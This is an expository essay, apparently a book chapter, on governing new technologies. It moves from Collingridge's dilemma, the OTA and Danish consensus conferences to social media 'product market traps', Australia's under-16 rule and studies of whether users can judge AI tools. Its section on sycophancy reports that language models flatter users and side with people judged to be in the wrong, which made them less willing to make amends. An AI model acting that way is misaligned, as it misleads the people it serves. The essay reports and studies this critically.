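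Collingridge pointed to a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Tarring the roads solved that problem. Traffic jams and exhaust fumes became serious much later, after people had chosen homes and jobs they could reach only by car.

The FDA eased the dilemma by letting a drug reach people in stages, so that it could learn about the drug's effects while it could still refuse approval. It also tried to keep learning after sales began, requesting further research on 17% of the drugs it approved in 1983 and 45% of those it approved in 1985–86. This approach suits products whose main effects appear in the individual user. For other technologies, Collingridge advised choosing designs that would be easy to correct, since early forecasts would often be wrong.

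### Studies for Congress

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects before it is too late to act. In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they had to judge technical programmes on advice from the government scientists who wanted the money. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had no power to approve or ban technologies but was meant to give members independent advice and early warning of good and bad effects.

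Committee chairs, who might be acting for their committee's minority party, could request studies from the office. So could the office's governing board and, after consulting the board, the director. The board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. One early director, Russell Peterson, tried to set a broad agenda of his own, but board members resented this and he left after barely a year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*. His successor, John Gibbons, concentrated on what committees wanted to know.

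Staff worked with outside contractors and a panel of advisers to define each study's questions. They gathered evidence, consulted organised interest groups and sent drafts to reviewers. The final report set out the advantages and drawbacks of each option but did not recommend one.

The office's 1993 study of drug development shows the strengths and limits of this method. Its staff surveyed companies about three types of drug and found that trials had grown substantially between 1978–83 and 1986–90. Companies blamed the FDA. The study listed other possible reasons, including sales in more countries and trials meant partly to introduce doctors to a drug, and explained why the data could not show which was responsible. Industry sources alleged that some FDA reviewers called applications incomplete to delay the legal deadline, but the study did not investigate this.

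The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) counts about 750 assessments and other publications by the office, and says they helped shape laws and debate on energy, health care, national security and the environment. The influence of any one report is difficult to show. For example, the office found too little evidence in 1983 to support using lie detectors to screen employees, and Congress banned most private employers from doing so in 1988, but unions and civil-liberties groups had also campaigned for a ban.

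The office's best-known dispute was over President Ronald Reagan's plan to defend the country against nuclear missiles. A 1984 study for the office cast doubt on whether the system could work as hoped. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the study of political bias and of revealing sensitive information, and defence scientists disputed its technical accuracy. Gibbons asked three experts to review the study. They supported it, but Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence. The dispute convinced some Republicans that the office lent scientific authority to liberal policies.

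Many people also thought it was too slow. A report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained that some arrived well after Congress had decided. This was Collingridge's dilemma applied to a single bill, because the research that made a report reliable could also delay it until it was too late to use.

Republicans won control of both houses in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink the government. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, said the Office of Technology Assessment had done a good job but duplicated other agencies' work. Supporters tried and failed to save part of the office by moving its work to the Congressional Research Service and cutting its budget from $22 million to $15 million. It closed on 29 September 1995, according to its own publication, *The OTA Legacy*.

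The charge of duplication was weak. The Congressional Research Service mostly answered members' questions quickly, and the General Accounting Office mainly evaluated existing programmes. From 2002 Congress paid the General Accounting Office, later renamed the Government Accountability Office, to develop its own technology assessments, so the other agencies had evidently not filled the gap. But the closed office had few natural defenders, because a balanced report gives neither side of a dispute much reason to fight for the budget of the office that wrote it.

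### A Danish consensus conference

Some critics thought the American office relied too much on experts. Deciding which effects to study and how seriously to take them depends partly on values, and a report presented as objective can hide this. Denmark tried to make those values explicit by asking ordinary citizens to question the experts.

The idea came from an American method of 1977 in which experts met to assess medical technologies. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) describes how the Danish Board of Technology, a publicly funded body, turned this method into a meeting led by lay people. According to Participedia, an online collection of public participation cases, the board held more than 20 such meetings between 1987 and 2011. Their subjects included gene technology, human gene mapping and infertility.

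The board first chose a topic and selected a panel by lot. Panels usually had 12 to 16 members (Perko, 2025), who spent two weekends learning about the subject. They then decided what to ask and, as the Open University explains, which experts should answer. This gave them more influence than survey respondents have.

The panel put its questions to the experts at a public conference, where interest groups and policymakers also gave evidence. Some questions were factual. In 1995, for example, experts told a panel on gene therapy that patents could not cover medical treatments. Other questions had no technical answer, such as whether a treatment was worth its risks or who should pay for it. The 13 members of the panel on infertility met in the Danish Parliament from 29 October to 1 November 1993.

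Afterwards the panel wrote a report for politicians and the public. Its members were supposed to reach agreement through discussion, without bargaining or majority votes. Parliament did not have to follow their advice. After the first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, Parliament decided not to fund work on genetically altered animals in a research programme. The timing suggests the panel may have had some influence, but politicians could have made the same decision without it.

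A panel of 14 can't reliably represent a country. If the Danish public were evenly divided on a question, a randomly chosen panel would start with at least ten people on one side about 18% of the time. People could also decline to take part, so panels probably overrepresented those with spare time and an interest in the subject. A panel is better at showing which arguments persuade people who have heard the evidence than at measuring public opinion.

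The conferences dealt with Collingridge's dilemma by asking people what they wanted from a technology while decisions about research money could still change its direction. Panel members could not know what the technology would eventually do, but the conferences were cheap. The Co-Intelligence Institute's *The Danish Board of Technology* puts the board's annual subsidy at about $1.7 million, a third of which paid for assessments by experts and citizens. The Danish government dissolved the board in 2011, and a private foundation took over its work.

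## The internet and social media left to their users, 1997–2026

In the 1990s, Danish panels questioned experts about technologies that had barely begun to spread. The United States took nearly the opposite approach to the internet. A company could launch a new online product without asking permission, and the government would deal with problems as they appeared.

### Products allowed by default

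A 1996 law, now known as Section 230, protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which President Bill Clinton's administration published in July 1997, called for private companies to lead and for the government to avoid unnecessary restrictions and keep any rules simple and predictable. Ordinary laws still applied online, including those against cheating customers. In 1998 Congress required sites to get parents' consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. But no agency examined social networks before they launched, whereas the FDA examined new drugs before they could be sold.

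Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, later defended this approach in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). The title means allowing new products by default and dealing with harms as they appear. Like Mill, Thierer put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to interfere, and accepted restrictions in advance only in extreme cases, such as a likely and irreversible catastrophe. Thierer argued that planning around the worst outcomes prevents a society from reaching the best ones, and that people adapt to new technology. Portable cameras alarmed Americans in the late nineteenth century, but people gradually worked out when it was acceptable to take a photograph.

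Many important uses of the internet support Thierer's case because nobody planned them. Tim Berners-Lee proposed what became the World Wide Web in 1989 to help physicists at CERN, a European laboratory, keep track of their information. YouTube's founders first planned a video dating site. In 2007 a Twitter user, Chris Messina, suggested putting # before a topic so that people could find each other's messages, and Twitter built this into its service only after users had adopted it. An official who had to approve these products in advance would have spent months studying purposes that turned out not to matter.

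The freedom that allowed these successes also allowed harmful uses that nobody planned, so a list of successes can't show that the policy did more good than harm. Economists have therefore tried to measure how much the services are worth to their users.

### What people say free services are worth

Most of these services are free, so spending is a poor measure of their value. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers instead asked Americans to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for money. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), they estimated that the median person would need $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without email and $322 to go without social media. Because users pay nothing, all of this value counts as consumer surplus. Those choices were hypothetical, but studies that offered people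 real money to give up social media have also found large values. In *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song cite estimates that a single social media platform produces between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of consumer surplus a year in the United States.

Each question is about one person leaving while everybody else stays, so these figures may not measure benefit. Someone might demand $50 to give up Instagram because they enjoy it, or because their friends arrange every party there. If the figures do measure benefit, leaving the internet to its users was a great success.

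The amounts people demand to leave social media also fit poorly with how they feel afterward. In an earlier experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and others, the median Facebook user wanted $100 to stay off the site for four weeks. Yet leaving raised users' reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, about enough to move a person from the median to the 54th percentile. The improvement was small, but losing a product worth $100 a month should have made users feel worse.

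### The TikTok and Instagram experiment

Suppose a student would be $10 better off if Instagram did not exist, but $50 worse off if she were the only one of her friends without it. She will keep using it unless someone pays her at least $50 to stop. An economist who sees only that $50 will record a benefit from a product that leaves her $10 worse off.

 This is a product market trap, with the same structure as the hockey players' problem with helmets.

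Let *u*(1, *X*) be what using the platform is worth to her when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) what staying off it is worth. Both are relative to a world without the platform, which counts as zero. The usual measure of consumer surplus is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*), or −10 − (−60) = 50. The value of the platform's existence is *u*(1, *X*) alone, or −10. She is in a trap because her consumer surplus is positive but the value of the platform's existence is negative.

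Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tried to measure both numbers in a 2023 study of more than 1,000 American college students. A program offered each student a sum to leave a platform for four weeks, then raised or lowered the offer until it found the student's price to within $20. If the researchers selected that student, a computer would draw a random offer, and the student would leave the platform for that amount only if it met their price. Students therefore had no reason to exaggerate, because someone who would leave for $60 but holds out for $100 gains nothing if the offer is $120 and misses a deal they wanted if it is $80.

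Each student considered three situations. In the first, only that student would leave. In the second, the researchers would also have asked every other participating student at the university to leave in return for money. In the third, the student chose whether all participating students would leave or none would. The researchers promised to pay the others just enough to make up for their loss, so the student could choose without worrying about them.

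Students who chose a shutdown then had to say whether they would still want it if the alternative was to keep the platform running and receive, say, $40. "Willing to pay" therefore means that they turned down money rather than spending their own.

| Average value of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| User leaves after others have had offers to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
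| Everyone leaves, according to users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves, according to users and nonusers together | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

Together, the $55 and the $24 imply that the average user would be $79 worse off as the only person without TikTok than if nobody had it. Nonusers wanted a shutdown even more than users did, and would have paid an average of $65 to shut down TikTok and $39 to shut down Instagram. They had never chosen these products, so a measure based on users' choices leaves out their losses.

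The evidence is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users would have paid something for a shutdown, compared with 46% of Instagram users. Answers about Instagram varied so widely that its $6 average loss is statistically indistinguishable from zero; the margin of error runs from a loss of about $20 to a gain of about $7. The Instagram result does show that most of the $47 disappears once everyone leaves together.

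### How far to trust the figures

Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same test on map apps, where people should miss out on little when others use them. Students wanted $49 to give up maps alone but only $17 if everyone gave them up, a fall of $32. The fall for Instagram was $53. Part of the social media result may therefore reflect something besides missing out, such as a dislike of big technology companies or of other people's phone use. If such dislikes accounted for the whole $32 and applied equally to all the apps, correcting for them would turn TikTok's $24 loss into a gain of about $8, and Instagram's $6 loss into a gain of about $26. That correction is probably too large, but the possibility of a smaller one makes the average loss less certain than the finding that many users feel trapped.

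The campus shutdown also never took place. The researchers told students they would carry one out at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students, but the survey company's panel included only about 7% of undergraduates at the colleges in the study. The researchers acknowledge that their wording came close to deception. Students in the Instagram and maps groups put the chance of reaching the target at about 45%, so most of them probably took the question seriously.

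Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. In the final sample, 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused to take part, so the volunteers liked it less than other students did. The answers also covered only four weeks during the summer holidays, when students may depend more on their phones to keep in touch. Older adults and children may answer differently.

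The ranking of the two platforms reversed when users answered a simpler question. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, although 60% would have paid for a four-week shutdown on campus. For Instagram, 57% said they would prefer a world without it, and 46% would have paid for the shutdown. Wanting a month's break with classmates evidently differs from wanting a product gone for good.

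Traps may exist for other products too. In a survey of 500 Americans that used hypothetical questions, 44% of people who owned luxury-brand products preferred a world without those brands, and 91% of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. A later experiment with parents tested whether AI creates similar pressure.

### Why poor self-control is a different problem

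Some people spend too long on social media because they mean to stop after ten minutes and don't. Allcott and colleagues studied this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study counted Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers as social media, so its figures include some ordinary browsing.

The researchers paid randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group, which suggests that some of their earlier use had been habit.

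Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Without being paid to do so, 89% set limits, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the time-limit tool for three more weeks, which a person with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

Allcott and colleagues used these results in a model of how people choose and estimated that poor self-control, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The excess was less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They estimated the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. That is well below even the lowest estimate of one platform's consumer surplus, so people can overuse a product and still gain from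 having it.

A time limit can help with overuse but not with a trap. A student with perfect self-control may spend an hour a day on TikTok because quitting by herself would cut her off from her friends, and locking her phone would do the same. Someone who scrolls past bedtime can benefit from a lock even if nobody else uses one. In terms of the four conditions, the student can't refuse without penalty, while the late-night scroller has trouble reversing a mistake.

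The two problems can also reinforce each other, because one person's overuse gives their friends more to miss. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wanted a world without the platform why they still used it, 76% of those on Instagram mentioned a fear of missing out and 11% mentioned addiction. On TikTok, the figures were 40% and 33%. Some students may therefore have wanted a TikTok shutdown partly to limit their own use.

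The time-limit experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so common. Its participants were 34 years old on average and had answered advertisements on Facebook. The researchers guided them through setting their limits, and the tool would probably have had less effect if they had needed to find it in a settings menu themselves.

### Remedies for traps and overuse

In a product market trap, a company can gain users by making non-users worse off. TikTok, for example, hides comments from people without accounts, and X hides full threads from them. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, think their findings apply most directly to such features. They suggest that regulators scrutinise these features and perhaps change the default number and type of notifications. A new default would restrict users less than a ban, because those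 who wanted more notifications could turn them back on. But they concede that rules for the algorithms that select posts would be difficult to write.

They also consider a tax on use. It would discourage people who join reluctantly and so reduce the pressure on everyone else, but it would make the platform less useful to those who stay. Companies might cancel its effect by paying users back. The experiment suggests that some small tax would help students like these, but it can't show how large the tax should be for a whole country.

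Groups could instead agree to take time off together. Some of the researchers founded a company, Nomo, that works with retailers to promote this, so they have a financial interest in the idea. Their results suggest such agreements may be hard to sustain. Students still wanted an average of $39 to leave TikTok after others had received offers to do so, so many people who joined an agreement would be tempted to go back.

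Parents have tried an agreement of this kind in Wait Until 8th, an American pledge not to give children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when they are about 14. According to Allcott and colleagues, it has attracted more than 145,000 families. The pledge takes effect only when ten families from the same grade and school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a smartphone.

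Allcott and colleagues favour better time limits to reduce overuse. Most phones let people override a limit at once, but people may stop using limits that they can't override. A delay of a few minutes could let the temptation pass while still allowing someone to send an urgent message. Governments could require companies to offer such limits prominently or switch them on by default. Allcott and colleagues also point to the courts, citing a Los Angeles case in which jurors decided in March 2026 that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million.

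Neither group of researchers recommends banning social media for adults, many of whom value it. Both discuss restrictions for children, though Allcott and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows whether children are better off with no social media than with unregulated use. The Australian government has restricted children's use without waiting for an answer.

### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty if they get around the rule. In principle, the rule could free children from the pressure to have an account, because a child without one would no longer be the odd one out.

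The platforms removed accounts in large numbers. The regulator, eSafety, reported that the rule had affected 4.7 million accounts soon after it began and another 310,000 by March 2026, according to EMARKETER's *70% of Australian minors still use social media*. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta alone counted 1,536,000 removals from Facebook and Instagram in the first year. But a child can have several accounts and open new ones, so these totals don't measure how many children left.

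Surveys show a much smaller change. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compared answers the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, gave shortly before or around the start of the rule and about three months later. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks, with or without their own account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%.

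Independent studies had similar results. Researchers led from the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but not among 12- and 13-year-olds. A later study surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026 and found that 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024, but this comparison could easily miss a modest fall because it involved few teenagers and different ones each time.

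Many children kept their accounts without having to get around an age check. In the official survey, the most common reason for still having an account, given by 50.2%, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Some said the platform had guessed their age wrongly (18.2%), and some had listed themselves as 16 or older (37.1%). In the Newcastle study, 15% to 19% of adolescents reported using a fake account, and 9% to 29%, depending on the platform, used someone else's.

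According to *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government has since doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million, and in October 2026 the communications minister expected the regulator to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube.

So far, the rule has had little measurable effect on children's lives. eSafety found that most reported little or no change in their well-being, offline activities or problematic internet use, and 65.4% thought the restrictions had not affected them at all. They did use messaging services and online games more often than before. These results are weak evidence of what would happen if most children left social media, because most have not. A child who loses her account while her friends keep theirs may even be worse off, because she misses what they share.

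Children's beliefs shifted in the direction the theory of traps predicts. The share who agreed that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. The share of parents who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. The survey had no comparison group outside the ban, so publicity or other events could explain some of these changes. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

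## Whether users can tell if an AI tool helps them, 2022–2026

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 without needing permission, and Americans were free to adopt it, as they had been with TikTok. People who try an AI tool may misjudge whether it helps them. This can be a more basic problem than that of students in a social media trap, who often knew they would prefer life without the app. Since ChatGPT's release, several experiments have compared what users believed about an AI tool with what it did for them.

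### The case for leaving AI to its users

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, called for a pause in AI development while experts agreed on safety rules. *Calls to regulate AI ignore how consumers help shape innovation*, a reply published that year by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues for leaving AI to its users because people discover what a technology is good for by using it. Companies that sold early music downloads assumed that listeners would want to own the files, but many preferred streaming once internet connections became reliable. Like Thierer, the foundation therefore opposes early restrictions, and it warns that they could also protect today's companies from new competitors.

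The essay also argues that users help improve the product. Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods as facts, which is known as hallucination. By 2023 users had reported a far wider range of these errors than the programmers could have anticipated. Keeping the public away from AI until experts declared it safe would therefore have excluded the people most likely to find its faults.

Relying on users' judgment works well for faults they can see. A listener knows whether she likes a song, and a cook can taste whether a chatbot's recipe is any good. But people report a hallucination, such as a false statistic, only if they notice it. The argument for relying on users also assumes that developers will improve their products by giving customers what they like, which is true only if customers prefer better answers.

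In *Standing Up to Technology*, written at the end of 2023, the computer scientist Cal Newport wanted people to be much more willing to turn technology down. He called this "techno-selectionism" and thought it was becoming more acceptable. One of his examples was the Writers Guild of America, a union that had banned certain uses of AI in making television shows. That was a group decision, but most of his advice is for individuals.

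People often adopt a tool because it could plausibly do them some good, but nearly everything passes that test, as Newport points out in *On Additive and Extractive Technologies*. He suggests asking whose interest the tool ultimately serves. He calls an old-fashioned telephone additive because it helps a boy talk to his grandmother, which is worth doing anyway. He calls Instagram extractive because it is just enjoyable enough to keep people scrolling while it makes money from their time and data.

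Newport's question is useful for spotting products designed to waste people's time. It is less useful for judging a chatbot's medical advice, because a well-meaning company's chatbot can still give wrong answers. Selective users also have to estimate how much a tool helps them, and those who overestimate this will keep the tool under Newport's test as well. Both arguments therefore depend on how well users judge the tools.

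### What users say AI is worth

Users value AI highly. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated that generative AI was producing $172 billion of consumer surplus a year in the United States by March 2026, up from $116 billion in July 2025.

They asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month in return for a sum of money. A computer chose the sum at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and each person answered only once. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

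Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(α + β ln *p*)))

Here *p* is the sum on offer, α sets how willing people are to accept at all, and β sets how quickly acceptance rises with the sum. The average value of AI to its users is the area under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each sum. Suppose 60% of users would refuse any offer below $10, 20% would refuse any offer between $10 and $100, and everyone would accept $100. The average value would be 0.6 × $10 + 0.2 × $90, or $24.

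The average was $124.50 a month, which, multiplied by 115 million adult users and 12 months, gives an annual total of $172 billion. But the median was only about $11, so half of all users would have given up AI for a month for about that amount or less. The average is much higher because a minority value AI very highly. About 12% of respondents turned down $500. The researchers counted each of their valuations as $500, and these respondents still account for $60 of the $124.50.

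A national total has to use the average, because a dollar of benefit counts equally whoever receives it. The median better describes a typical user. If everyone had valued AI at the median, the total would have been about $16 billion a year. The median value was $37 a month higher among regular users than among infrequent users, the largest difference for any characteristic the researchers measured. Neither college education nor the choice between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude made a clear difference.

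The trend fits Reason Foundation's account of how people discover uses for AI. In a smaller survey in late 2024, the median user wanted only 52 cents to give up AI for a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of adults under 65 who used generative AI also rose, from 45% in August 2024 to 56% in November 2025. The tools improved over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from people learning to use them.

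The $172 billion estimate could be too low because the $500 limit leaves out some value and respondents may have forgotten the AI built into search engines and other services. It could also be too high because the question was hypothetical. The estimate leaves out effects on other people and long-term effects on the user, such as losing skills. Like the values people put on social media, it may also partly reflect a fear of being the only one without the product.

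A more basic limitation is that this kind of survey relies on users' own judgment of a tool's value. Peruna's customers would also have demanded money to give up their tonic. To find out whether AI users judge any better, researchers need to measure the tool's effects separately.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced programmers. The programmers maintained large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and had worked on them for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, that took about two hours each. Before each task, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A computer then randomly decided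 whether they could use AI for that task.

The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut the time by 20%. Economists and AI experts who heard about the trial in advance predicted that AI would cut the time by almost 40%.

The programmers in the study that found a 19% slowdown mainly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced. They were also harder to help than most programmers because they knew their own projects so well. A year earlier, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave one complex task to 96 Google engineers and found that AI made them about 21% faster, although the margin of error was large (*How much does AI impact development speed?*).

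The programmers' misjudgement is likely to matter for longer than the slowdown, because its causes don't depend on which AI model they used. No programmer did the same task both with and without AI, so they could not see what would have happened otherwise, just as a patient who took Peruna for a cold could not. The measured times came from the programmers' own reports, so they had the information to correct their impression but had not compiled it.

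Even a programmer who kept careful records would need many of them to tell whether AI saves time. Suppose task lengths have a standard deviation of half the average, and the programmer tosses a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a 20% difference with 80% reliability takes about 200 tasks. At two hours each, that is ten weeks of full-time work, and there may be a new version of the tool by then. If AI halved the time, about 30 tasks would be enough. Users can therefore notice a very large improvement fairly soon, but can easily mistake a modest loss for a modest gain.

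### A follow-up without a fair comparison

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers were moving to AI agents, which can edit files and run programs with little supervision. The trial involved 57 programmers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that AI had reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both estimates were uncertain, and the plausible range for the returning programmers ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase.

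METR thought the true time saving was probably larger, because programmers and tasks with larger savings were missing from the study. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

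Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Five take ten hours each without AI and two hours with it, and the other five take two hours either way. AI would reduce the total from 60 hours to 20. If the programmer submits only the second five, to avoid the risk of having to do a ten-hour task without AI, the trial will show that AI makes no difference.

The agents also made time harder to measure, because people often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concluded that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

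One of the later programmers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The group's reluctance to give up AI isn't necessarily better evidence than the measurements, since the programmers in the first trial had also been sure that AI saved them time. The later programmers may have been right, because people can notice a large saving without careful records. They may also have wanted AI because it made the work less tedious, a real benefit that a count of hours doesn't measure.

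Surveys produce much larger estimates. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same people thought their work had become 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. Both answers can be right. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten, but the chart adds so little to the project that the researcher would not have made it without AI.

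METR had reasons to think that even the lower figures were exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who found AI most useful may have been the most likely to do so. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the programmers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their work. METR also looked at seven people who said on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. It found public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

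Together, these studies suggest that by 2026 AI was helping many programmers, and that they were better at telling that it helped than at estimating how much. A rough idea of the benefit may be good enough for someone deciding whether to pay $20 a month, but it is a poor basis for deciding how many programmers to hire.

### Choosing between AIs of hidden quality

Even people who correctly believe that AI can help them still have to choose a product. Akerlof's theory of used cars predicts that markets work badly when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this with 330 people in *When Life Gives You AI*. Participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or a patch of skin looked cancerous. They could answer each question themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AIs. Each correct answer earned them about ten US cents.

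Good AIs were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, while earlier research suggested that people would be right about 55% of the time. So on average a good AI earned 27 coins per question, a bad one 4.5, and a person answering alone 16.5. In one version of the experiment, six of the ten AIs were bad, but participants saw only the AIs' names. Someone who picked one at random could expect

0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins,

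which is 3 fewer than they could expect from answering the question themselves.

Other participants also saw an accuracy score for each AI. All four good AIs had high scores, but so did two of the six bad ones, as if they had done well in a test that did not reflect real use. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an AI with a high score is good:

Pr(good | high score) = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 2/3

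The same answer comes from counting, since four of the six AIs with high scores are good. Someone who picks one of those six can expect

2/3 × 27 + 1/3 × 4.5 = 19.5 coins,

which is 3 more than they would expect from answering alone. A label that was wrong about a third of the bad AIs was therefore enough to turn a bad bet into a good one.

When six of the ten AIs were bad, participants who saw scores earned about 24 more coins over ten questions than those who saw only names. They chose better AIs but did not use AI more often. Still, they picked bad AIs about 15 percentage points more often than they would have by always choosing one with a high score. When nine of the ten AIs were bad, the gain from seeing scores was too small to distinguish from chance.

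People learned much less from their own experience. They found out after every question whether the answer was right, yet their estimates of how many AIs were bad barely improved over the 30 rounds. They overestimated the number of bad AIs when these were rare and underestimated it when they were common, so they used AI too little in the good market and too much in the bad ones.

Even people who can identify a good tool may turn it down. Another 30 participants could see exactly which AI was good, and it was right far more often than they were likely to be, but they gave it only 58% of the questions. This cost them an average of 147 coins. They may have overrated their own judgement or preferred to decide for themselves.

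The experiment was harder for users than a real market in two ways. It replaced the AIs after every question, so nobody could go back to one that had worked, whereas a satisfied ChatGPT user can keep using ChatGPT. The bad AIs also did worse than chance, which is rare for a product people pay for. The experiment was easier in another way, because users of real AI tools often never find out whether an answer was right.

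### Advice that flatters the user

Some faults, such as sycophancy, make people like an AI tool more. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 models and tested how people responded to it. The models' replies endorsed what users had done 49% more often than human replies did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models' replies supported the writer 51% of the time.

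In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their past with one of two versions of GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more likely to want to use it again.

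This experiment alone doesn't prove that people prefer worse advice. It had no neutral version, and nobody knew who had been at fault in the quarrels. Some people who disliked the critical version may have been right to dislike it, since it would have blamed them whatever they had done. Two other experiments are better evidence, because their 1,605 participants imagined being someone whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each participant read a single reply that either approved or disapproved. Those who read an approving reply again felt more in the right and thought better of the reply than those who read a disapproving one.

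Among half of these participants, some were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. They trusted replies labeled as AI-written less, but those replies influenced them just as much. So warning people that advice comes from an AI may do little to protect them from flattery. Participants also described the flattering AI as fair and objective about as often as the critical one.

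Flattery is a problem for the Reason Foundation's argument that users' feedback steers technology towards beneficial uses, because developers train models partly on what users like, and users who reward flattery will get more of it. But users can notice extreme flattery. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after a public backlash against its flattery. A milder version might not have provoked enough complaints for OpenAI to withdraw it.

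The models listed in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers tested them between March and August 2025, and companies have since released many newer ones, so the 49% does not describe the chatbots of late 2026. The finding about people's preferences should last longer, because the researchers controlled how much the AI flattered. But they compared blanket approval with blanket disapproval. A chatbot that disagreed tactfully, and only with good reason, might be just as popular as one that flattered.

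### Medical questions

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey of American adults who used AI for health information, in which 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to seek care. A mistake at that point can be dangerous, because someone who wrongly stays at home may never see a doctor who could correct it.

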